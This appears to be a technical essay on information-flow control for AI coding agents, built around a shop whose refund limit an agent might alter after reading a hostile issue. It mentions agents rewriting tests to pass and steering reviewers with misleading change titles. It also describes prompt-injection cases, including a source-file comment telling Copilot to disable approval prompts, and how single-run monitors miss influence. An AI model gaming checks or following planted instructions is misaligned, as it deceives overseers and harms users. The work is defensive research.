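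This protection relies on the observation that a successful attack on current models needs a long text, and it doesn't track labels. But a short hint can also be harmful, such as "Set max_refund to 10000", which has 23 characters. The planted instructions told the agent to write or delete a file, so the test could detect success immediately. A patch that fixed the reported bug but also changed what a payment function does would not have counted as an attack.

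The Microsoft researchers who developed FIDES have also worked with GitHub to add flow control to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. The feature is experimental and off by default. Microsoft gives no test results and says the feature covers only selected tools from the GitHub server.

All these systems make their last check when the agent calls a tool, such as one that writes a file. But code the agent writes may take effect much later, when another program runs it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) studies a related case, in which an application puts outside text into a prompt and uses the model's answer in its own code. Its tool, PRISM, predicts whether the text can reach a dangerous operation, so that a taint tracker can continue past the model. This is again a prediction, however, and the application's code already exists and can be analysed.

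The harness would have to save the context's label with every line of code the agent writes and pass it to the taint tracker before the merge. The tracker would also need a different rule for constants. It normally treats them as trusted, but if the agent wrote `10000` into the code after reading issue 42, that number is as untrusted as the issue.

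## When does an edit have no influence on a protected effect?

Labels record where an agent's data may have gone, but they can't show whether the data made a difference, so a tracker can block a 60-euro refund that E1 doesn't affect. Noninterference is a direct test for influence that compares the service's payments with and without the edit.

### The definition and its form for edits

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for systems with several users. A group *G* doesn't interfere with a group *H* if nothing *G* does changes what *H* sees.

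Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ be what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w*. Write purge(*w*, *G*) for the same sequence without the commands from *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦purge(*w*, *G*)⟧ᵤ.

Researchers mostly apply noninterference to secrets, but the first example in the 1982 paper concerns integrity. If the commands that create, change or delete a file don't interfere with *u*, they can't change what *u* reads from it. Zhang (2010) adds in *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* that *u* can be a device or a file instead of a person. For the shop, *G* is the agent and *u* is the payment provider.

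An agent's edit isn't an ordinary command, because it changes the program or its settings. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, concluded that models of this kind have to count programs among a system's inputs if they are to treat causes properly. The same step works for edits. Let *x* be every input the agent can't change, such as customers' requests, and let Pay(*e*, *x*) be the list of payments that the service makes on input *x* after edit *e*. The agent has no influence on payments if, for every *x* and any two edits *e*₁ and *e*₂ that it may make,

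Pay(*e*₁, *x*) = Pay(*e*₂, *x*).

The choices include making no edit. It is enough to compare each edit with no edit, because two edits that both leave the payments unchanged produce the same payments. When the service refuses a refund, the list of payments is empty, so a missing payment counts as a difference.

The shop can use this condition to test either an agent's permissions or a single edit. To test permissions, it applies the condition to all the edits the agent may make. An agent that may write anything to `limits.yaml` fails, even if it has only ever changed the log colour, because it could have made E1, while an agent that may set only the log colour passes. To test a single edit, the shop fixes *e*₂ as no edit. E1 fails this test and E5 passes.

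The test of a single edit can be more precise than a taint tracker. If a developer also changes `refund` to convert the amounts in E3 back to euros, the payments are the same as before, so the two changes together pass the test. A taint tracker still raises an alarm about E3. Goguen and Meseguer made a related complaint about flow analysis, which chains possible flows together and ends up with many cases that can't occur.

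### Why watching one run is not enough

After E1, a customer asks for a refund on a 500-euro order and the service pays. The same run could occur in a shop whose limit has always been 10,000 euros. We can see the agent's influence only by comparing this run with one that has the same request but not the edit, in which the service refuses.

Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a monitor sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it can't detect any violation of a requirement like this one. Every run agrees with itself, so a system that could produce only that run would meet the requirement. Flagging the run would be a false alarm for that system, so the monitor has to let every run pass.

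The paper's example is about secrecy. A scheduling assistant may reveal which hours are free, but not why the others are taken. It offers slot 10 in a run where a busy hour is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where that hour is a confidential interview. Each offer looks fine by itself, but comparing them shows that the reason for the busy hour affected the answer.

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge runs like these, one step at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight models never objected, and Kimi-K2.6 objected in 3 trials, not much more often than it objected to harmless runs. When the same models saw both runs together, eight objected in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick objected in 17. A more capable reviewer would therefore not help the shop much if it still saw only one run.

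The remaining options are to accept false alarms (as taint tracking does), test many runs afterwards, or compare runs directly. A rule such as "never pay more than 100 euros" can be checked on a single run, but it is a different rule and would allow E4.

### Pairing the service with a copy of itself

Most tools that check programs also reason about one run at a time. Self-composition gets round this by building a new program that contains the original twice, so that a single run of the new program contains two runs of the old one. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) gives the standard form. If *C* is the program and *C*′ is a copy with every variable renamed, then noninterference becomes

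{trusted variables equal their copies} *C*; *C*′ {trusted variables equal their copies}.

If the condition on the left holds before the combined program runs, the condition on the right must hold when it ends. For the refund limit, the paired program looks like this:

```
def paired(account, amount, mode, limit1, limit2):
    paid1 = None
    if amount <= limit1:
        paid1 = (account, amount, mode)
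    paid2 = None
    if amount <= limit2:
        paid2 = (account, amount, mode)
    assert paid1 == paid2
```

The last line makes the program fail if the two copies pay differently. Whether the agent influences payments has become an ordinary question, namely whether this program can ever fail. It fails exactly when the amount lies between the two limits:

min(limit1, limit2) < amount ≤ max(limit1, limit2).

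A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, can find such an amount automatically. Given the limits 100 and 10,000, it might return 500. For E5 it would find nothing, because neither copy reads the log colour, and this result holds for every possible order.

*ct-fuzz* (2019) states the general result that a program that can't crash is secure exactly when its self-composition can't crash either, and uses this for automated testing. The self-composition crashes when two comparable runs of the program give different results, so a tool that tries many inputs and looks for crashes also finds breaches of noninterference.

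Doubling a large program can make it too hard to check. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who found that existing tools couldn't verify many realistic programs this way. They blamed the redundancy of the doubled program and doubted that the tools would ever improve enough.

Later work reduces that redundancy. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) duplicates only the parts of the program that depend on the input in question and interleaves them with the rest. The function above does the same, since the two copies share one account, one amount and one mode. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) chooses which copy moves at each step. In one example, a secret number determines when a program leaves one loop and enters the next. The tool pauses one copy while the other moves from the first loop to the second. The two results then stay equal throughout, which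 is much easier to prove.

### What a thousand past orders can show

The shop could also test an edit by replaying old requests with and without it. To avoid moving money, it would replace `pay` with a function that only records its arguments. Suppose it replays 1,000 past orders, all under 100 euros:

| Edit | Result on the 1,000 orders | A request that reveals the difference |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | No difference | A refund on a 500-euro order |
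| E2 | Every payment has a different mode | Any order up to 100 euros |
| E3 | Every result is different | Any order up to 100 euros |
| E4 | A difference only if the changed order is among them | The changed order |
| E5 | No difference | None exists |

The replay catches E2 and E3 on the first order, but it could miss E4. If the agent changed one order out of 50,000 and the shop picked its 1,000 at random, the chance of including that order is 2 per cent.

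E1 and E5 give identical test results, although E1 can cost the shop thousands of euros and E5 is harmless. Adding more test orders under 100 euros wouldn't distinguish them. One order of 500 euros would, but a person or a solver has to come up with it.

### Comparing two versions of a program

Developers have long faced a similar question when they merge changes made to separate copies of a program. An ordinary merge tool compares lines of text and gives no guarantee about how the merged program will behave. *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (Horwitz, Prins and Reps, 1989) presents an algorithm that takes the original program and the changed versions and determines whether the changes interfere. If they don't, it produces a merged program that contains all the changes.

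The algorithm uses program dependence graphs, whose edges connect each statement to the statements that supply its values and to the conditions that decide whether it runs. In *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*, Horwitz and Reps describe how these graphs and program slices can help developers compare versions. A statement behaves the same way in two versions if its backward slice is the same in both and both versions finish.

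The shop could treat its settings as constants in the program and compare the slice from `pay` before and after an edit. E5 leaves the slice unchanged, so it passes without test runs. E1 changes a constant in the slice, so the comparison detects it.

This comparison takes less computation than self-composition but is less exact. Yang, Horwitz and Reps point out in *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations* that the 1989 algorithm doesn't recognise rewrites that keep a program's meaning. If a developer replaced `amount <= limit` with `limit >= amount`, the slice would look different even though no payment would change.

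A merge algorithm also has a different purpose from a guard. According to *A theory of program modifications*, the 1989 algorithm treats every change in a version's behaviour as significant and requires the merged program to preserve it. If the agent made E1 while a developer worked on something unrelated, the algorithm would find no interference and would keep the new limit.

An agent's edit can conflict with someone else's. Suppose the agent converts the order amounts to cents while a developer writes a monthly report that adds them up in euros. The two changes touch different files, so a text-based tool merges them without reporting a conflict, and the report's total is 100 times too high. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) defines interference to cover such cases. Two changes interfere if the merged program fails to preserve the new behaviour of either change,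 or the behaviour that neither was supposed to alter.

These conflicts are fairly common among human developers. *Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions* (2024) cites an earlier study that found behavioural conflicts in 3 to 28 per cent of merges, depending on the project. The 2024 paper treats a flow of information between two developers' changes as a sign of possible interference. The 2023 paper uses lightweight static analysis to look for interference, because full dependence graphs take a lot of computation. This analysis detects many real cases, but developers may have to spend considerable time on false alarms.

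### Running an experiment

The shop can't analyse a program whose code it doesn't have, such as its payment provider's. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) suggest studying such a program through experiments. They prove that a group of inputs interferes with an output exactly when those inputs have a causal effect on it while the other inputs stay fixed. Methods for measuring causal effects therefore also measure interference. They used these methods to study how Google's advertising system used information about visitors.

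For the shop, an experiment on an edit could go as follows:

1. Draw a sample of refund requests, including some above the current limit.
2. Prepare two identical copies of the service. For each request, toss a coin to decide which copy gets the edit.
3. Run the request on both copies and record what each would pay.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

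The coin toss matters because the copies may differ in some way nobody has noticed. If the edit always went to the same copy, the shop might mistake that difference for an effect of the edit.

A permutation test does the calculation in step 4. It swaps the labels "edit" and "no edit" within the pairs in every possible way and counts how many arrangements give a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the copy with the edit pays more in all ten of ten pairs, only 1 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements gives a difference that large, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.1 per cent.

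A result of no difference is harder to interpret. Pandey and colleagues ran a paired experiment to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a scheduling assistant, revealed the reasons for busy hours. They found no leaks in 80 episodes. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The bound is 3.7 per cent for 80 trials and 0.3 per cent for 1,000 trials. It only covers cases drawn in the same way as the sample, so testing a thousand orders under 100 euros supports no conclusion about an order of 500 euros.

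The experimenters also have to decide what counts as a difference. Pandey and colleagues' first analysis indicated a significant leak, but when they read the answers, they found that the assistant had offered the same hours in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. In the shop, two runs will nearly always differ in transaction numbers and times, so a comparison should leave these out.

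Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method limited to a system's inputs and outputs, even a well-run experiment, can establish with certainty that interference is present or absent. A system that ignores its inputs could have produced the same observed outputs. When the shop has the code, as it does for `refund`, self-composition or slicing gives a stronger answer.

### When the system contains a language model

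Suppose the shop adds a language model that reads each complaint and decides whether a refund is due. The same complaint may now lead to a payment on one run and a refusal on the next, even if nobody has edited anything, so a difference between two runs no longer proves that an edit caused it.

Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires that, for the same trusted inputs, the chance of each payment be the same whatever the agent has edited. This is harder to test, because an edit might change a probability only slightly, for example by raising the chance of a refund from 50 to 50.01 per cent. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle such questions for every possible system.

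Programs that call a model may also fail to finish, for example because a policy check stops them. For their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, Garby and colleagues needed a definition that covered both randomness and unfinished runs. In this language, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can send the model a message, run code that the model returns, or use a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

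The definition is termination-insensitive, meaning that untrusted data may affect whether a program finishes but nothing else. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each outcome *o* for two inputs that differ only in untrusted data. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs don't finish. The two sets of probabilities are compatible if a third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome. This comes down to

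Σ max(μ(*o*), ν(*o*)) ≤ 1.

Here is an example with two invented edits to the service that reads complaints:

| | Pays | Refuses | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Edit A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Edit B | 70% | 20% | 10% |

For edit A, the larger values are 60 and 40 per cent, which add up to 100, so the definition allows it. The difference could come entirely from which runs failed to finish. For edit B, the larger values add up to 110 per cent, so the edit must have influenced the decision itself. E1 also fails on an order of 500 euros, because the service always refuses without the edit and always pays with it.

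Garby and colleagues prove that two compatible sets of probabilities differ by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 10 per cent here. If every run finishes, the two sets must be equal. The allowed difference therefore matters little for a reliable service, but it could hide a real change in one that often hangs.

#### What the proof covers

Garby and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that every program in the calculus meets this definition. The theorem covers agents that write and run their own code, and it holds whatever the model returns. Another theorem connects the definition to the interpreter that runs the agents. This theorem takes the model's answers as an extra input, fixed in advance, so the interpreter behaves like a program without randomness.

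The theorem about the interpreter assumes that the model's answers follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. Developers also have to label data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

Programs in the calculus can also endorse data. A program that does so keeps the guarantee for secrets but loses the one for integrity wherever it endorses something. The shop mainly needs integrity, so how much it can rely on the proof depends on how carefully the program endorses data.

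#### Results on banking tasks

To test the calculus, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori. The model first writes a plan and tries it on an artificial bank account. Because this account contains no untrusted data, the model can safely learn from error messages and fix its plan. Randori then runs the finished plan on the real account, so it avoids the retry loop that can leak secrets in CaMeL.

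They compared Randori with CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, running each task three times. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of the runs:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The margins of error, about 20 percentage points or more in each direction, are too wide to rank Randori against CaMeL with its policy checks off. Turning on the checks roughly halved CaMeL's completion rate, while Randori's checks were always on. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the model include endorsements in its plan, which probably explains part of its advantage over CaMeL with checks on.

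Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models, but most of those runs are not evidence that the flow checks work. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, so planning before reading was enough to stop it. Both successes were among the 423 runs of the other combinations.

Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed those contents, so the agent paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the attack but couldn't have completed the user's task.

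### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing only the payments can miss a change in their order relative to the user's inputs. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) gives the example of an attacker who delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it. The inputs and payments are the same, but their order is wrong. Dongol therefore compares a single list that contains both trusted inputs and effects. This catches the late payment but does not measure how much time passes. An edit that made every refund a week late would pass if no other trusted input or effect occurred in that week.

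The one bit of influence allowed per run can also accumulate across runs, as in CaMeL's retry loop. Ten runs that each finish or fail can form 1,024 patterns, enough to encode any whole number up to 1,000. If another program reads those failures and acts on them, an agent could use them to send that program a refund limit.

The result also depends on which programs count as part of the system. Suppose a separate script watches the shop's logs and pauses refunds when it finds a red message. The refund service passes the test for E5 on its own, but the service and the script together fail if the agent makes ordinary messages red. Tschantz and colleagues had the same problem with Google, because an advertiser might change which ads Google showed in response to a visitor's data. Before relying on a proof, the shop has to find every program that reads something the agent can change and that can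 affect a payment.

### An agent that is asked to change the limit

The main objection to noninterference is that it forbids useful work. If an employee asks the agent to raise the refund limit to 200 euros, the agent has to influence payments to do so. The strict rule rejects this edit for the same reason it rejects E1. Dongol makes the more general point that a useful agent breaks the rule by design, because it pays the amount on an invoice and replies to whoever sent an email. The rule therefore needs stated exceptions unless the agent should never affect payments.

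Dongol's alternative, relative integrity, compares the agent with a reference agent instead of requiring no influence at all. The reference agent follows the same plan and reads the same kind of material, but never obeys instructions in it. An attacker may cause only those effects that some untrusted text could also cause through the reference agent. For a request to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, this gives the following results:

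| The invoice | Relative integrity |
|---|---|
| Is an ordinary invoice | Accepts the payment |
| Tells the agent to pay Mallory instead | Accepts the payment |
| Tells the agent to pay Mallory as well | Rejects the extra payment |
| Tells the agent to delete Bob's email | Rejects the deletion |

The payment to Mallory passes because the attacker could simply have put Mallory's name in the payee field.

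Dongol also applied the test to CVE-2025-53773, a real flaw in GitHub Copilot. A comment in a source file contained instructions for the agent to turn off approval prompts in the workspace settings and then run a command. The reference agent would never have run that command, so the test rejects it. VS Code now prompts the user before an agent edits the workspace's settings files.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a similar relaxation, in which untrusted data may influence an agent's decision only through content relevant to the task. Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and false statements can also be relevant.

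Relative integrity would reject E1 if an employee had only asked for a new log colour. But it doesn't cover a mistake that the agent makes regardless of what the untrusted text contains, as might happen with E3. It also doesn't ensure that a value is right. If an employee asks the agent to apply the refund limit given in issue 42, and the outsider has written 10,000 euros there, the reference agent would set the same limit, so E1 passes.

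## How can a rule allow some influence and forbid the rest?

The shop needs an exception to noninterference so that the agent can raise the refund limit when the finance department wants a higher one. The exception can be a declassification, which relaxes secrecy, or an endorsement, which relaxes integrity.

A shop that wants to restrict what an agent can influence mainly needs endorsement. If the finance owner approves a refund limit that the agent wrote, the limit's label changes from U to T and the refund service may use it. Declassification matters when an edit causes a program to send secrets out. Sending the customer list to the accountant is already a declassification, and an edit that changes the address turns it into a leak.

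Software should decide separately whether to trust a value and whether to publish it, because a trusted value may still need to stay secret. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, for example, endorsing a secret password marks it as trusted but leaves it secret.

### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort exceptions by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They write mostly about secrets but suggest that the same criteria apply to endorsement.

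An exception that answers only some of the questions can fail. In one example, a policy lets a program log up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase but doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and put together the whole number.

For the refund limit, the shop could answer all four:

| Question | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| What? | A new value for `max_refund`, at most 200 |
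| Who? | The finance owner approves it |
| Where? | In `limits.yaml`, through a reviewed change |
| When? | Before deployment |

A change to 150 passes if the finance owner approves it in `limits.yaml` before the shop deploys it. The same change fails if the agent writes it directly to the live server, if someone in another department approves it, or if the approval comes after deployment. A change to 10,000 fails no matter who approves it. The finance owner would have to change the rule first, and this extra step protects the shop against one careless click.

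The fixed maximum is important because a rule that allowed increases of up to 10 per cent would let the agent get from 100 to over 10,000 in 49 approved steps, much like the attacker who collects card digits.

The rule can also be written as a weaker form of noninterference. Let *g*(*e*) be the new limit if edit *e* meets all four conditions, and the current limit if it doesn't. As before, Pay(*e*, *x*) is the list of payments after edit *e* on the inputs *x* that the agent can't change. Then for every *x* and any two edits *e*₁ and *e*₂,

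if *g*(*e*₁) = *g*(*e*₂), then Pay(*e*₁, *x*) = Pay(*e*₂, *x*).

This rule adapts delimited release, a definition for secrets. For E1, *g* is 100, as it is with no edit, so the payments must also be the same. They differ on an order of 500 euros, so E1 breaks the rule. To satisfy the rule, the service must keep using 100 until a new value has met all four conditions.

Now suppose the agent makes an approved change of the limit to 150 and also rewrites an account number, as in E4. For this edit *g* is 150, as it is for the approved change alone, but the payments differ. The combined edit therefore fails, and the approval of the limit doesn't cover the new account number.

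### Four principles for checking the rule

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four principles that a definition of security with exceptions should satisfy. The right-hand column gives an example from the shop of each principle being violated.

| Principle | Requirement | A rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Rewriting code that contains no exceptions, without changing what it does, leaves the verdict the same | Accepts `amount <= limit` but rejects `limit >= amount` |
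| Conservativity | Without any exceptions, the rule is ordinary noninterference | Lets the agent alter small payments although nobody has approved an exception |
| Monotonicity of release | Adding an exception can't make a secure program insecure | Rejects a program because someone endorsed a value that was already trusted |
| Non-occlusion | An exception can't hide other flows | Accepts E4 because the same change contains an approved limit |

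Non-occlusion is easy to overlook. Sabelfeld and Sands construct a naive definition of security that accepts a program if its runs look the same to the attacker or if one of the runs uses an exception. This definition satisfies the other three principles but still lets the use of an exception hide other leaks. Ordinary code review can have the same flaw, since reviewers often approve every file in a change with one click.

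They treat a policy's failure to satisfy any of the four principles as a sign of a possible weakness, but don't insist that every policy satisfy all four. When they applied the principles to their own earlier definitions, they found anomalies that nobody had noticed.

### When an attacker can steer the exception

An exception that covers all four questions can still be unsafe if the attacker can influence how the program uses it. Researchers have proposed three conditions to prevent this.

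Robust declassification requires that an attacker who changes data learn no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives an example program that violates this requirement by publishing *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret and *u* is an untrusted value that starts at 0. Someone who only watches sees 0 and learns nothing, but an attacker who sets *u* to 1 sees the secret. In the shop, *u* might be a scaling factor in a settings file and *s* the company's bank balance.

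Transparent endorsement requires that a program endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. This rule matters because a program can pass on data that it can't read. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a password checker that endorses the user's guess and compares it with the stored password. If faulty code supplies the stored password itself as the guess, an attacker passes the check without learning the password.

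A shop could make this mistake with a deployment script that accepts a new limit only if the finance owner's secret approval code comes with it. An agent that can't read the code might be able to write a reference to the variable that holds it. The script would then compare the code with itself and accept the change. Agents that handle hidden variables, as in CaMeL and FIDES, are designed to pass on data they haven't read, so their endorsements need particular care.

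Nonmalleable information flow combines the two conditions for programs that both endorse and declassify. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction, in which the auctioneer endorses two bids, compares them and announces the winner. Alice bids 500. Bob can't read her bid, but he submits "Alice's bid plus 1" and wins with 501. Kanniwadi and Myers call this mauling, which means changing data in a way that depends on other data that the attacker may be unable to see.

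The attack works because of the label on both bids. The label looks very strict, since neither bidder can read the bids alone, but it lets Bob's bid depend on Alice's without breaking any flow rule. If the label on Alice's bid names only Alice, her bid may no longer flow into Bob's, and the attack fails.

### Comparing a real attacker with a weaker one

Kanniwadi and Myers restate all these conditions with a method from cryptography that compares a real system with an ideal one. Here the program stays the same and only the attacker changes. A program *p* is secure if, for every real attacker *A*ᵣ, there is a weaker, ideal attacker *A*ᵢ such that

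⟦*p* | *A*ᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A*ᵢ⟧.

The double brackets stand for the program's trusted outputs together with what the attacker reveals, and ≈ means that the two bracketed results match. When they match, the real attacker gains nothing from its extra powers. For example, a real attacker might be able to read a variable that always holds 42. This ability is harmless because an ideal attacker who can't read the variable can also announce 42.

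The conditions differ only in what they allow the ideal attacker to do:

| Condition | Changing untrusted data | Reading public data |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Yes, but without mauling | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes, but without mauling | Yes |

The auction fails because an ideal Bob, who has to choose a number without using Alice's, cannot produce the real Bob's result for every bid she might make.

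Kanniwadi and Myers find two faults in earlier definitions, including the one Myers published with Cecchetti and Arden in 2017. The first is that they depend on where endorsements and declassifications appear in the code, and not only on what the program does. If the auctioneer ignored both bids and always returned 0, Bob couldn't gain anything by mauling. The 2017 definition would still reject this program because the program contains the same endorsements.

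The other fault concerns so-called inept attackers, who don't make full use of their abilities. For example, a program might publish *u*₁ if a secret is true and 1 − *u*₂ if it is false, with both untrusted values starting at 0. Someone who only watches already learns the secret, so no attack can reveal more. But an attacker who sets *u*₁ to 1 makes the program publish 1 in both cases and learns nothing. A simple version of the old definition would count this useless attack as a violation, so the definition needed complicated conditions to exclude it. The new definition doesn't count it as a violation, because an equally inept ideal attacker matches it.

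The paper's main theorem is about programs that pass a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check before the program runs. Any attack on such a program matches an attack by someone who can act only at the exceptions, either by supplying a value where the program endorses one or by reading a result where it declassifies one. Kanniwadi and Myers proved this in Rocq, a tool for computer-checked proofs.

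Suppose the refund service were written in such a language and endorsed data in one place, where it accepts a new limit. The theorem would then guarantee that the agent can affect payments only through that limit. A version that also sent payments to account numbers written by the agent would fail the type check. But the theorem doesn't establish that the exception is wise, so someone still has to check that the code enforces the maximum of 200.

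The proof covers a small language without random choices, so it doesn't extend to a program that calls a language model. It also assumes that trust relationships stay fixed while the program runs, and it doesn't rule out attacks that only stop the program from finishing.

### Code review as an endorsement

A reviewer's approval turns the agent's edit into trusted data, so the agent shouldn't be able to influence the approval. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest calling an endorsement robust if untrusted data doesn't affect the decision to endorse. *The LLMbda Calculus* applies a version of this rule automatically. If an endorsement runs because of untrusted data, its result stays untrusted.

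A coding agent can influence a review through the change's summary, which the agent often writes and many reviewers read first. If E1 arrives in a change titled "Tidy log settings", the finance owner might approve it without opening the file. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, warn that attackers can mislead administrators into carrying out an attack for them. A program outside the agent's control could instead write the summary by comparing the old and new settings, so the finance owner would see "`max_refund`: 100 → 10,000".

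Tests are also an endorsement if the shop accepts a change because they pass. But if the agent raises the limit to 10,000 and changes the test to expect 10,000, the test only compares one of the agent's numbers with another. This can happen even if agents write tests as well as people do, as *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reports for Claude's Python tests.

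Agents also see the test results before they finish. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. Such an agent can keep changing the code or the tests until everything passes. To detect tampering, the study checked for removed assertions, newly skipped tests, and versions that passed the current tests but failed the original ones. The shop could run its old tests from a copy that the agent can't edit. If an old test expects a limit of exactly 100, it will also reject an approved change to 150, so someone other than the agent has to update it.

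The agent may even be able to choose the reviewer. If a file in the project names the finance owner as the required reviewer, an agent that can edit the file could replace that name with a less careful colleague's, and the approval would then look valid. Arden and colleagues observe that many formal models assume only a trusted administrator changes such policies. The shop can't assume this if the agent can edit the file, so it should protect the reviewer's name at least as strictly as the limit.

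*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) uses a stricter version of robust endorsement. The new value must not influence the expected value or the checking procedure. One component has no access to the new value and derives the expected value from trusted sources. A fixed program then compares the two. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted.

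For the shop, the finance owner could enter 150 in a separate form, and a program could compare it with the value in `limits.yaml`. The protection is weaker if the finance owner copies the number from the agent's summary, because the agent has then influenced both numbers.

### Exceptions in current agent systems

Most coding agents make exceptions by asking the user for approval, and constant prompts lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

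A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the dangerous commands were also easier to spot than a new refund limit would be.

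Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they look more closely at larger decisions. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this only weakly supports asking the finance owner once about the limit instead of asking about every command.

Some users replace individual approvals with standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which in practice allows almost anything. The user's permission is clear because the user wrote the rule, but the rule hardly limits what the agent can do. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and checks the commands anyway. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

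Other systems define their exceptions more narrowly. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a single-use permission for one particular agent, recipient, message and version of the source data. If the data changes after approval, the permission no longer applies. A language model may block a release or refer it to someone else, but it can't allow one. In *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a risky action goes ahead only if the task requires it and its target is authorised, and no explanation written by a model can remove a label. With SafeFlow, the average attack success rate fell from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent, and false alarms occurred on 4.6 to 7.2 per cent of harmless tasks. A language model still assigns the first labels, so its mistakes carry over into the rules.

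*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, an example of declassification that protects personal data an agent might send to someone else. Unless the owner consents to a release, a separate language model compares the protected records with the outgoing message and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. In tests, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative.

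By Seip and colleagues' standard, this check isn't robust, because the model reads a message that an attacker may have shaped. They give the example of an agent looking for a package that prints coloured text. If a second model judges whether a name found in a forum is the right one, an attacker can publish a package whose name claims that it is. Their own system, SA-CUA, operates a computer through its screen and accepts such a name only if it matches a trusted source, such as the user's instruction or a list of known packages. It asks the user to clarify the task at the start if necessary, but doesn't ask for approvals along the way. The results with the model Qwen3.8-27B were:

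| Test | Completed without protection | Completed with SA-CUA | Attacks that succeeded without protection | Attacks that succeeded with SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions mixed into the task | 95.4% | 86.2% | 46.2% | 0% |
| A false value in place of the right one | 53.4% | 50.9% | 43.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary computer tasks, no attack | 58.3% | 30.6% | | |
| Ordinary web tasks, no attack | 90.9% | 50.5% | | |

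The false-value tests are the most relevant to the refund limit because the attacker changes a value instead of giving the agent a new goal. SA-CUA stopped all of these attacks with little loss of useful work, but it completed only a little over half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Many of these ordinary tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm, such as a seller's description of a laptop.

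The zero attack rate also depends on which sources the researchers trusted. They accepted GitHub as a reference, although outsiders can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

### The exception as the weak point

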